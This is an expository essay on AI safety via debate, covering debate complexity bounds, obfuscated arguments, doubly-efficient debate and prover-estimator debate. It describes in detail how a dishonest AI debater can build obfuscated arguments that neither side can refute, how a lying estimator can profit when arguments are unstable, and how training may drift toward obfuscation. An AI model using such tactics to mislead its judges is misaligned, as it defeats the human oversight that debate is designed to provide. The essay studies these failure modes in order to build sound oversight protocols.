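The upper bound also turns lower bounds on lookups into lower bounds on circuit size. If somebody proved that a function needs at least log n + 6 lookups, then log s + 3 would have to be at least log n + 6, so every circuit for the function would need at least 8n gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, in February 2026, that would have been a breakthrough for any explicit function, meaning a specific one in P or NP. Most functions need circuits of exponential size, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but the best lower bounds for explicit functions were only linear, as *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) puts them at about 5n gates for circuits without XOR gates and 3.1n for circuits with every kind of two-input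 gate. In April, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), nobody could name a function in NP that needed 10n gates. Mishra and Santhanam then raised the 3.1n bound to 3.5n, as *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports.

The barrier was overcome on 24 November, using a paper on the speed of matrix multiplication written by an unreleased OpenAI model. One of the paper's intermediate results concerns list distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains a repeated word. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, explains the consequence for circuits and credits it to Weis. For a list totalling N bits, a circuit needs at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where η is a fixed number above zero. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir also noticed this, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's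 AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI had not flagged it. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's result to ordinary circuits, which establishes that η exists but gives no value for it.

For long enough lists, this exceeds any fixed multiple of n, including 8n. A debate bound of log n + 6 would therefore no longer set a record for circuits. A bound that exceeds log n by an amount that keeps growing with n still could. For example, a bound of 1.01 log n lookups would imply at least n^1.01/8 gates, which eventually exceeds n times any power of log n.

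The implication does not hold in reverse, so the new circuit bound does not mean that debates about lists require many lookups. A circuit can sort the list and compare neighbouring words with on the order of N log N gates. Under the gate-by-gate protocol, the judge then needs at most log N + log log N lookups plus a constant. For a million bits, log log N is a little over 4.

### Judges who toss coins

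Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much it must read, although randomness often lets algorithms read less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each of the question's n bits can affect the answer, a judge who may err a third of the time must read at least log n − 3 bits. They take two questions that differ only in bit i and have opposite answers, and construct one transcript that honest debaters could have produced for either. The judge can tell the questions apart only by reading bit i, and it must read about log n bits to find out which of the n bits that is.

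This seems to contradict a much older theorem. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge with O(log n) coin tosses can settle every question in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. An honest Alice always wins when the answer is "yes", and an honest Bob wins at least half the time when it is "no". Ten independent checks would therefore let a false claim through less than once in a thousand times.

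Spot checks of an ordinary transcript would not achieve this. If one gate in a million is wrong, a judge who picks a gate at random will almost certainly miss it, so the debaters must write in a code that spreads every error widely. One code that Condon and colleagues use replaces a message with the parities of all subsets of its bits. A three-bit message has eight subsets, so its encoding is eight bits long, and the encodings of any two different messages differ in exactly four places. Because this code makes long messages exponentially longer, they apply it only to short pieces of a second, more compact code.

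The construction has two stages. In the first, the judge reads a few statements in full. Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for the variables of a formula, and in every round each writes out all the lines of play they have had to answer so far. The judge reads the last two statements and, if they share a finished line, uses it to decide the debate. If they don't, a debater has been stalling, and the judge compares the last two statements with a randomly chosen pair of earlier ones, where a stalling debater will usually have contradicted their last statement or left a challenge unanswered. With 100 variables and 10,003 rounds, the judge accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 2 percent.

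In the second stage, the debaters encode their statements. Alice adds a last round of proofs that the first-stage judge would have sided with her, or that Bob encoded something incorrectly. She writes these proofs in the format of the PCP theorem. This result from the early 1990s shows that any NP witness can be rewritten so that a randomized judge can check it by reading a constant number of bits.

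All this makes the debate much longer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* reduces the length to almost that of the original judge's computation. If that computation uses s gates, the debate takes s bits times a power of log s. Drucker uses codes designed for conversations over a noisy line, which work even if an adversary corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits. These codes let an honest Bob make the debate "stable", so that when Alice is wrong, the transcript differs in a constant fraction of places from every transcript that would have let her win. With a final proof from Alice, the judge then has a good chance of detecting that she is wrong from a few random lookups.

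The two results are compatible because they count different things. Condon and colleagues let the judge read the entire question and count only the bits read from the debate, whereas the log n minimum comes from the need to find the right bit of the question. If they also counted bits read from the question, the minimum of log n − 3 would apply to their judge too. Coin flips matter when reading the question isn't counted. In the gate-by-gate protocol, the judge uses nearly all the lookups to read the address that Bob supplies, while in a checkable debate the coin flips determine the address. Without coin flips, Condon and colleagues note, a judge who reads a constant number of bits can settle only P.

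For human oversight, it matters a great deal whether the bits the judge reads from the question are counted. In the contract example, each bit of the question is a ruling by a person, so a judge who reads the whole question needs all 1,000 rulings, however little of the debate the judge reads. Debate query complexity is the more useful measure there.

### What the count leaves out

Debate query complexity does not limit the debaters' work or the length of the transcript. Alice writes a million values so that the judge can look at three, and Bob has to know which of the million is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list as an open problem whether the judge can still read only a logarithmic number of bits when the debaters' power is limited. The measure also leaves out the judge's knowledge of the circuit. That is reasonable for the running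 tally, whose wiring anyone can work out from a gate's number, but an irregular circuit with a million gates would need a wiring diagram much longer than the 23 bits.

The count also weights all bits equally, which can overstate how much work a person must do. Software can follow a 20-bit address, so the person judging the contract debate only has to make one or two rulings, and the number would be the same for a contract of a million clauses.

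But that holds only if a person can rule on one clause alone. Clause 612 may be defective only because of a definition in clause 40, and then the judge must read both, and perhaps everything in between, to produce a single bit. The problem is worse in a checkable debate, where a typical bit is the parity of a scattered set of other bits and means nothing to a reader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human rulings affect the total, and whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theorem allows.

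## What happens when neither debater can find the error?

The PSPACE theorem assumes Bob can do as much computation as he needs to find a false subclaim. Real debaters have limits that a dishonest Alice can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano had encountered them in debates between people over physics problems.

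An obfuscated argument has a great many steps. Only a few are false, but they are enough to make the conclusion false. If Bob checks steps at random, he will probably never find a false one. He can truthfully tell the judge only that any given step is very likely correct and that at least one is false.

### A number with hidden factors

Suppose the question is whether N is prime, where N is the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each. Alice says N is prime.

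Bob can quickly find out that she is wrong. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 221 the remainder is 16, so 221 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 13 and 17. Some composite numbers pass this test, so in practice people use a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast even for 2,048-bit numbers.

Alice now argues by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors. She only has to rule out factors from 2 up to the square root of N, a number about 1,024 bits long, because a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. She splits this range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor of N. Bob picks a half and she splits it again, until after about 1,024 rounds a single candidate is left and the judge divides N by it.

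Only one candidate in the range divides N, the smaller of its two prime factors. In every round that leads towards it, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, and Bob would have to factor N to know which. Alice doesn't know either, but she doesn't need to, because she says "no factor here" every time, which requires no computation.

### The step that fails

The proof that debate can settle every PSPACE question relies on two facts. When Alice splits a false claim into halves, at least one half is false, and Bob can tell which. The first fact still holds for N. The second holds if Bob has unlimited computing power, but a realistic Bob can't tell which half is false. Some sequence of choices leads to the factor, so Bob has a winning strategy, but he has no feasible way to compute it.

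If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims and the debate goes d levels deep, there are q^d possible endings. If only one of them exposes her and Bob guesses at every level, he finds it about once in q^d debates. That is once in a million debates with ten subclaims and six levels, and about once in 2^1024 in the factoring debate.

Repeating the debate does not help much. An honest Alice always wins and a dishonest one loses only one debate in q^d, so the judge needs on the order of q^d debates to tell them apart. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer with enough computing power for that many debates could instead have both sides write out their arguments in full, then use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check every step.

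Random checks work on arguments whose conclusions stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires at least 1 percent of the final steps to be false, about 460 random checks will find a false step with 99 percent probability. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument if it is small enough or robust enough for random search to find a flaw, but they believe that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them.

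### Why the judge cannot take Bob's word for it

The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that Alice is wrong, even though he knows she is, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument by saying the same thing. Barnes and Christiano show this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a challenge. The honest debater says that the number has factors, based on the result of a certain test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar replies that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. The honest debater has no stronger reply to the liar's claim that the number has no factor below some number X and none above it. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and any step the judge inspects will almost certainly be correct.

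Barnes and Christiano admit that the judge could still resolve this case. The honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a gap in a short proof, so failing to find a gap is good evidence that there isn't one. They don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble for debate, but they worry about arguments where no such explanation is available. An expert may sense from long experience with similar problems that an approach is messy, but it is hard to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

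Researchers have looked for other signs that might identify obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument does not follow the reasoning by which the debater reached the answer, but an honest debater may also have to replace private shortcuts with steps the judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments are long, and one bad step can invalidate them, but that is also true of many honest arguments.

### Is factoring still hard?

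There is still no publicly known fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and that it did not break a 2,048-bit key. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) still described keys of 2,048 bits and more as secure.

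Then on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems or publish the methods. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed on a discovery and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA is secure only if factoring is hard, so somebody may already have a much faster factoring method, although a weakness in RSA need not involve faster factoring. Whether factoring is hard is now less certain than it was a few months ago.

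If factoring turned out to be easy, Bob could win the debate about N, but Alice could still obfuscate elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that uses no number theory, and hidden coins make it concrete. Suppose that somebody has tossed several coins and covered each with a cup before anyone could look. Alice wants to prove that 7 is even. She makes two claims:

1. Coin A shows heads.
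2. If coin A shows heads, then 7 is even.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply Alice's conclusion. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Claim 2 is therefore false if A shows heads, and claim 1 is false if A shows tails. Exactly one of them is false, and Bob can only guess which. Alice then splits whichever claim he challenges into two more, using a new coin. She supports claim 1 with "if B shows heads, then A shows heads" (1.1) and "if 1.1 is true, then A shows heads" (1.2). She supports claim 2 with "if C shows heads, then claim 2 is true" (2.1) and "if 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true" (2.2).

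| Coins | The only false claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tails, B heads | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| A tails, B tails | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| A heads, C heads | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| A heads, C tails | 2.2 | 1/4 |

After 20 such splits, there are about a million possible final claims, and still only one is false. The judge lifts the 20 cups that the last claim mentions and nearly always finds that Alice was right.

Barnes and Christiano suggest that a liar arguing in ordinary language would look for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make, that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts the subclaim, asserts that it supports the answer, and does the same with whatever the opponent challenges. After enough rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions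 that the wrong answer follows easily.

### How often should one expect this?

Nobody has measured how common obfuscated arguments are outside the physics problems. When a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked whether physics was special, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that machine-learning models might be better at using such arguments than people, who are not naturally very good at it. The same reader suggested that Bob could open a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated, but this fails if his reasons for suspicion are intuitions that he can't justify to the judge.

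Another reader thought the problem had little to do with most bad arguments, because people with opposed worldviews each hold mutually supporting beliefs and so never get as far as comparing proofs step by step. This may well be true of political and religious disputes, but it doesn't make debate any safer for the technical questions it is meant to handle.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen, describes a more hopeful case. The commenter observes that an obfuscated argument has to spread its probability of error thinly over many steps. This is easy for questions about factors, but it may be hard for many other questions, and the debaters may be able to tell that it is hard. Most lies would lead to a contradiction before the error was spread thinly enough.

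The reply distinguishes weak obfuscation from strong obfuscation. Weak obfuscation is probably common. When Alice is asked for the best X, she offers the best she has found after some thought, though she may know that more work would turn up something better. A Bob with more computing time can then usually find it, and a developer can check whether the verdict changes when one side gets more resources. Factoring is different because Bob has no factor at all until he has the whole answer. Theorists would like to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with some special structure that a protocol could use against Alice.

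I would not take much comfort from the rarity of such arguments in everyday life.

Training rewards debaters for winning, so if obfuscated arguments exist for a question, a debater has an incentive to find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that the problem arose in human debates without anyone planning it. They call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training may drift towards it and stay there.

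### Doubly-efficient debate

The first repair stops Alice from choosing how the argument splits. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters argue about the run of a specific program M, whose code everyone has. A debate is "doubly efficient" if it requires little computation from both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time. The judge's running time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of a single oracle query, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than the question's length or, ideally, stay constant.

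Their deterministic theorem covers any question that a program M can answer in T steps with S bits of memory, where M may ask for human rulings along the way. For every such question there is a debate protocol with these costs:

- Each honest debater takes on the order of T log T steps.
- The judge takes on the order of S log T steps.
- The judge asks for a fixed number of human rulings, however large T and S are.

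The protocol is the halving debate from the PSPACE proof, and the debater with the right answer always wins. Alice runs M once, records the run, and takes her midpoints from the record. In each round, Bob checks her midpoint by running M over the first half of the disputed stretch. After about log T rounds, the judge checks that Alice's configurations are well formed and carries out the one remaining step. If that step is a human ruling, the judge asks a person.

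Each of Bob's reruns is half as long as the one before, so together they take on the order of T steps. Tracking M's position in its memory adds a factor of log T. Being honest in the debate therefore takes little more computation than answering the question alone.

For a hard PSPACE question, T can be exponential, so Bob cannot run T log T steps and still cannot find the error. When T is polynomial, he can always find it by running the whole computation. In the debate about N, the program M would be a primality test. Alice would have to claim that the test outputs "prime", and Bob would run it and find where her record differs from his, so the debate would never involve the intervals.

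In a second protocol, the judge's work does not depend on how much memory the computation uses. Alice writes out the whole run, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge reads only the bits relevant to that step, as in the gate-by-gate protocol for circuits. If the run has T steps and each query to the human oracle is l bits long, the judge's work is on the order of l log T. For a run of a billion steps with a million bits of memory, the judge reads about 30 million bits in the halving protocol. With queries of 1,000 bits, the second protocol needs about 30,000 units of work, ignoring constant factors. The paper also extends the method to oracles that answer at random and to solutions that Alice proposes herself.

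### A contract, clause by clause

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a contract drafted by a model. In this case, M could be an instruction to ask, for every passage, whether a competent lawyer would read it as the client intends. People carrying out M themselves would have to rule on every passage. In the debate, Alice writes down her predicted ruling for each passage, and Bob looks for a prediction that is wrong. A human rater sees only the passage Bob names.

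Brown-Cohen's 2024 post gives a historical example of why an opponent who reads everything would be useful. Robert Moses, an unelected official who shaped much of modern New York, drafted state laws in which a few inconspicuous phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. Debate would add an equally skilled opponent whose job would be to point out such phrases.

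Once training is over, the debate continues without the rater. The developer trusts Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection. The assumptions about Bob therefore matter, and the theorem supposes that he can accurately predict any human ruling. If Alice and Bob share a blind spot about some kind of clause, Bob will not object to clauses of that kind, and no person will see them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it would be enough for the debaters' predictions to be approximately correct.

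### The price of writing everything out

The honest debater can always win because the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge, has either been presented or is short enough for Bob to reproduce. The method can't settle a question whose complete justification is too long to produce. It therefore saves a great deal of human reading, but it covers only answers that a person with enough patience could have checked unaided. Barnes and Christiano reached a similar boundary in their own analysis of limited debaters. They wrote that if the debaters run in polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use randomness, although they had hoped for PSPACE and more.

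This excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in far more claims than they can support, in reasonable time, with a written argument whose every step a layperson can verify. Similarly, a model may have learned a rule of thumb from its training data, and the full argument for that rule might be about as long as the data. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) say that the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

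A human-checkable version of the argument should exist. Human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a simple machine can imitate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still make the argument too long for a person to check. If Alice reaches her answer in a million steps, and each would take a million steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has 10^12 steps.

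The natural remedy is for Alice to write only her own million steps and explain the one that Bob disputes, for a total of two million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows why this does not work in this form. Alice can assert steps whose answers she doesn't know. If one of the million is wrong and neither debater can tell which, Bob needs all of them explained, which again takes 10^12 steps. To avoid this, a protocol must let Bob win without identifying the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later achieved this for some arguments by having Bob state probabilities instead.

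## How can a debater win without locating the error?

In the debate about N, Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false. He doesn't know which one, but he can still assign probabilities. If Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, Bob can reply that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, presents a protocol that works this way. Alice, the prover, makes the claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong, and she can't do that if she doesn't know where her own error is.

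### One round

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes. Trusted software draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer. The debate then proceeds in rounds.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, the aggregator, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. It might be "true if every subclaim is true" or "true if most of them are".
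3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
4. The software draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregator, which gives 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's probability for the current claim, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
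5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob has just given it.

After d splits, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and this ruling replaces the draw. If the ruling depends on part of a witness, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies that part, so Alice cannot adapt it to Bob's numbers. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

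Nobody checks whether anything is true until the judge rules. The reward in step 4, averaged over the draws, is the gap between Bob's earlier estimate of the claim and the estimate that his new numbers imply. Alice therefore gains on average only if Bob contradicts himself and she has correctly said in which direction. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 4 and two splits, the initial reward is 1/64, and the stakes are 1/16 and 1/4 in the two rounds and 1 on the judge's ruling.

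### One false claim among ten

Suppose Alice says that N is prime. Bob runs a primality test and gives her answer a probability of 0, so she gets no initial reward. She then makes her ten claims about ranges.

Bob's ten probabilities must be consistent. If he gave each claim an independent 10 percent chance of being false, all ten would come out true in 35 percent of draws, which would contradict his certainty that N is composite. He avoids this by making each probability depend on how the earlier claims came out. He gives the first claim a 9/10 chance of being true. As long as every earlier claim has come out true, he gives the second 8/9, the third 7/8, and so on down to 0 for the tenth. Once a claim comes out false, he gives the rest probability 1. Every draw then contains exactly one false claim, so Alice gains nothing by alleging an inconsistency.

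She still has to pick a claim for the judge. Nine times in ten the claim is true, and Bob's estimate of 0.9 was too low by 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and his estimate was too high by 0.9. If she always says "too low", she wins 0.1 nine times for every time she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she always says "too high". If she splits her claim again instead, Bob spreads the remaining 10 percent over ten smaller ranges and gives each claim a 1 percent chance of being false.

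Under the older rules, this lie won almost every debate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a programmer submits all the logic for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer is unlikely to know where they are. A reviewer who doubts every part a little will be hard to prove wrong about any particular part.

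### Stability

A dishonest Bob can do the same to a true argument. If Alice presents ten correct steps that must all hold, he can insist that one of them is false and give each a 10 percent probability of being the false one. Alice knows that all ten are correct, but whichever step she picks, Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if misrepresenting her conclusion forces Bob to be badly wrong about at least one subclaim.

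Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, let z be answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and let M be the aggregator. The split is ρ-stable if, for every set of probabilities that Bob might give,

Pr[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρ · maxᵢ Pr[zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*].

The left side is Bob's error about the claim, and the right side is ρ times his largest error about any one subclaim. If ρ is small, Bob can be badly wrong about the claim only if he is badly wrong about some subclaim.

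Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. To make it look false, Bob has to deny that at least 17 of the 66 support it. Even if he spreads his denials as evenly as possible across the 66, he is off by 17/66, or about 0.26, on each. This gives ρ = 66/17, just under 4. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

If all q steps of an argument must hold, Bob needs to deny only one. He can spread that denial evenly over all q steps, so he is off by only 1/q on each, and ρ = q.

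ρ depends on the margin of the evidence as well as the rule. With the same 99 papers, ρ is about 2 if all of them support the claim and 50 if only 50 do, because losing any one of those 50 would reverse the majority. Researchers who combine many studies do a similar check by dropping one study at a time to see whether the overall conclusion holds.

### Why lying costs Bob more than it saves

When the argument is stable, Bob can pass a lie down from round to round, but his loss from it does not shrink. Suppose the claim about the papers is true, the debate has two splits, each with ρ = 4, and the stakes also grow by a factor of 4. An honest Bob gives the claim probability 1 and pays Alice the initial 1/64. A dishonest Bob says 0.2, which saves him 0.8/64 = 0.0125 on average, and Alice says that his probability is too low.

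If his numbers for the papers are correct, they imply that the claim is certainly true, and he is penalized for having said 0.2. If he adjusts them to fit 0.2, stability means he must be off by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 on some paper. Alice picks that paper, and he faces the same choice in the next round.

| When Bob's numbers become correct | His error by then | Stake | His loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
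| At the second split | at least 0.2 | 1/4 | at least 0.05 |
| Never, so the judge corrects him | at least 0.05 | 1 | at least 0.05 |

Each split lets the dishonest debater reduce his error by at most a factor of 4, and the stake rises by the same factor. He loses at least 0.05 to save 0.0125, so he would have done better by telling the truth.

With 99 steps that must all hold, Bob can gain by lying. He again says 0.2, and at the first split he says there is an 80 percent chance that exactly one step is false. The two claims are consistent, and he is off by only about 0.008 on each step. If he tells the truth from then on, he loses 0.008/4 = 0.002 and keeps most of the 0.0125.

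The developer could remove this profit by letting the stakes grow by a factor of 99 instead. But the initial reward, which is all an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob, would then be 1/99³, or about one millionth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the inverse of this reward as a rough estimate of how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. Under the older rules, a Bob who picked steps at random would need far fewer debates to find a single false claim among the 99² = 9,801 final ones. The halving debates from the PSPACE proof have the same problem on a smaller scale. Both halves must be correct, so ρ = q = 2, and the protocol saves nothing over checking every step.

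Completeness, the guarantee for an Alice who is right, requires a stable argument, but soundness does not. When Alice is wrong, Bob has no lie to hide and only has to give numbers that she cannot fault, which is no harder when the argument is unstable. If a developer uses the protocol on a question that has no stable argument, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing, though an honest one may go unrewarded.

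### The error in the first version

The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the mistake, and they are co-authors of the corrected paper of July 2026. The old definition limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that paper 2 is sound given that paper 1 is not. The new one limits his errors in marginal probabilities, such as the overall chance that paper 2 is sound.

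The two definitions give different results when Bob's errors are clustered. Suppose he is off by 0.1 on each of the 66 supporting papers. If his doubts about them are independent, 17 or more papers fail together in only about one draw in 5,000, and his error about the claim is negligible. Now suppose he instead assigns a 39 percent chance that 17 of the papers, chosen at random, are all unsound. He is still off by only 0.1 on each paper, but his probability for the claim is off by 39 percentage points. Some of his conditional probabilities are very far from the truth, so the old definition did not cover him. The new one does, and ρ = 4 allows for an error of up to 40 points.

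The old definition required ρ to be below 1, so Bob's error about a claim had to be smaller than his largest error about its parts. The new definition allows ρ to be larger than 1, but this reduces the reward for honesty.

### Where Bob gets his numbers

Equal probabilities are a good answer when Alice has no idea where her error is, but usually she will have some idea. For example, if she knows that her claims about one old software library are wrong twice as often as the rest, she can beat a Bob who treats all her claims alike. The proof of soundness constructs Bob by repeated correction, and shows that he can always take account of whatever Alice knows without doing vastly more computation than she does.

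1. Fix Alice's strategy, and start with a Bob who considers all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims equally likely.
2. Look for a test that exposes him. A test is a small program that may consult Alice. It reads a question, a set of answers and Bob's probabilities, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. It exposes Bob if its average output changes by at least some small amount δ when the true answers replace answers drawn from his probabilities.
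3. If such a test exists, shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
4. Repeat until no test exposes him.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a set of numbers in small steps. By known bounds on the method, it needs on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. A test based on the old library would expose the first Bob, and after the correction he would trust those claims less. Once the corrections stop, Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, because any difference she could detect would have served as a test and led to another correction.

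Alice's reward in a round is also the output of such a test, since it depends only on her choices, the drawn answers and Bob's numbers. Replacing the draws with the true answers therefore changes her average reward by less than δ. With the true answers in place, she would gain only if she knew in which direction Bob's previous estimate was wrong, in which case she could have exposed him one round earlier. So she gains less than 2δ per round on average. The rest of her total is the initial reward, which on average is almost exactly proportional to the share of questions she answers correctly.

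Nobody can carry out this construction, because step 2 needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. But the resulting Bob does not need them. He is a list of corrections, and to apply one, he runs a test that consults Alice. The argument therefore proves that a good Bob of moderate size exists, but training would still have to find him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both roles with a one-billion-parameter model and did not reach the honest equilibrium.

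Since Bob's program consults Alice, the proof assumes, as cross-examination does, that he has access to what she knows. Irving says in the comments on the 2025 post that some assumption like this is unavoidable. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### The theorem

The main theorem compares Alice's reward for playing honestly to her reward for playing any other strategy. Let n be the length of the question, q the number of subclaims per split and d the number of splits.

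- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a Bob against whom her payoff, averaged over questions, is less than Pr[her answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. His program has a size on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², and it may consult Alice at each step.

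A corollary covers equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy first. Suppose that each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε of questions, that η = ε/ρ^(d+1), and that neither debater could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategy. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 percent when ε is 1 percent.

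The factor of 5 can be derived by measuring payoffs in units of 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest Alice would earn at least 1 − 2ε, since the conditions may fail on a fraction 2ε of the questions. An Alice who is wrong on a fraction γ of them earns at most 1 − γ + ε against the Bob of the soundness theorem. In an approximate equilibrium, each player's payoff may fall short of that player's best reply by ε. If γ were more than 5ε, Alice could therefore gain more than ε by becoming honest, which the equilibrium rules out.

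The developer can also use the soundness bound to check whether training has worked. If Bob is close to his best reply and Alice's average payoff is near 1/ρ^(d+1), she must be answering nearly all questions correctly, whether or not anyone has checked that her arguments are stable. A low payoff means she is wrong too often or has no stable argument she can fully defend.

Without the requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim, the completeness result would be trivial or false. Irving points out that one can rewrite a problem as polynomials over a finite field and use their values at many points as evidence for the answer. This would make the argument stable, but a realistic Alice generally can't compute those values.

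Bob's size includes the term 2^(3q) because he writes down a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. The theorem therefore treats q as a constant, which in practice would have to be small. For ten subclaims the term is about a billion, and for the 99 papers it is about 10^89. Nine papers of which six agree would be more manageable, with ρ = 3 and a term of about 134 million. The required accuracy also increases Bob's size. With ρ = 4, two splits and ε at 1 percent, the factor 1/η² is about 41 million. Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only in the sense that it grows polynomially for fixed q. These figures are upper bounds from one construction, however, and a trained Bob might be far smaller.

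The guarantee holds only on average over questions. Suppose Alice makes a hundred claims that look equally plausible to both debaters, and one is false. A well-calibrated Bob gives each claim a probability of 99 percent, including the false one. Alice cannot exploit his error because she does not know which claim is false, but the debate about that claim will still reward her for a wrong answer. The guarantee is therefore enough to reward honesty in training, but it does not justify trusting a single verdict. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes this limitation for the same class of stable arguments.

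### Arguments that the protocol gives up

In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. Prover-estimator debate still does not distinguish them from long honest arguments. It rejects both kinds when they depend on every step, and Barnes noted that a protocol can always achieve soundness by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with the comment.

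This seems right, and it means that debate's success depends mostly on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving look for such arguments in independent evidence, following von Neumann's method of using majority votes to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. They leave open how often such evidence exists, and whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent. Barnes thinks that true answers without stable arguments are easy to find, though they may be rare, and gives the example of a model that has learned to translate without any example translations. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation. Barnes also suspects that the people in the early physics debates could have built more stable arguments by relying more on separate lines of evidence.

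Barnes would like a protocol that also accepts a delicate argument when the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a proof, because their concepts let them judge a proposed lemma without working through it. But their proofs still depend on every step, so prover-estimator debate does not take that ability into account.
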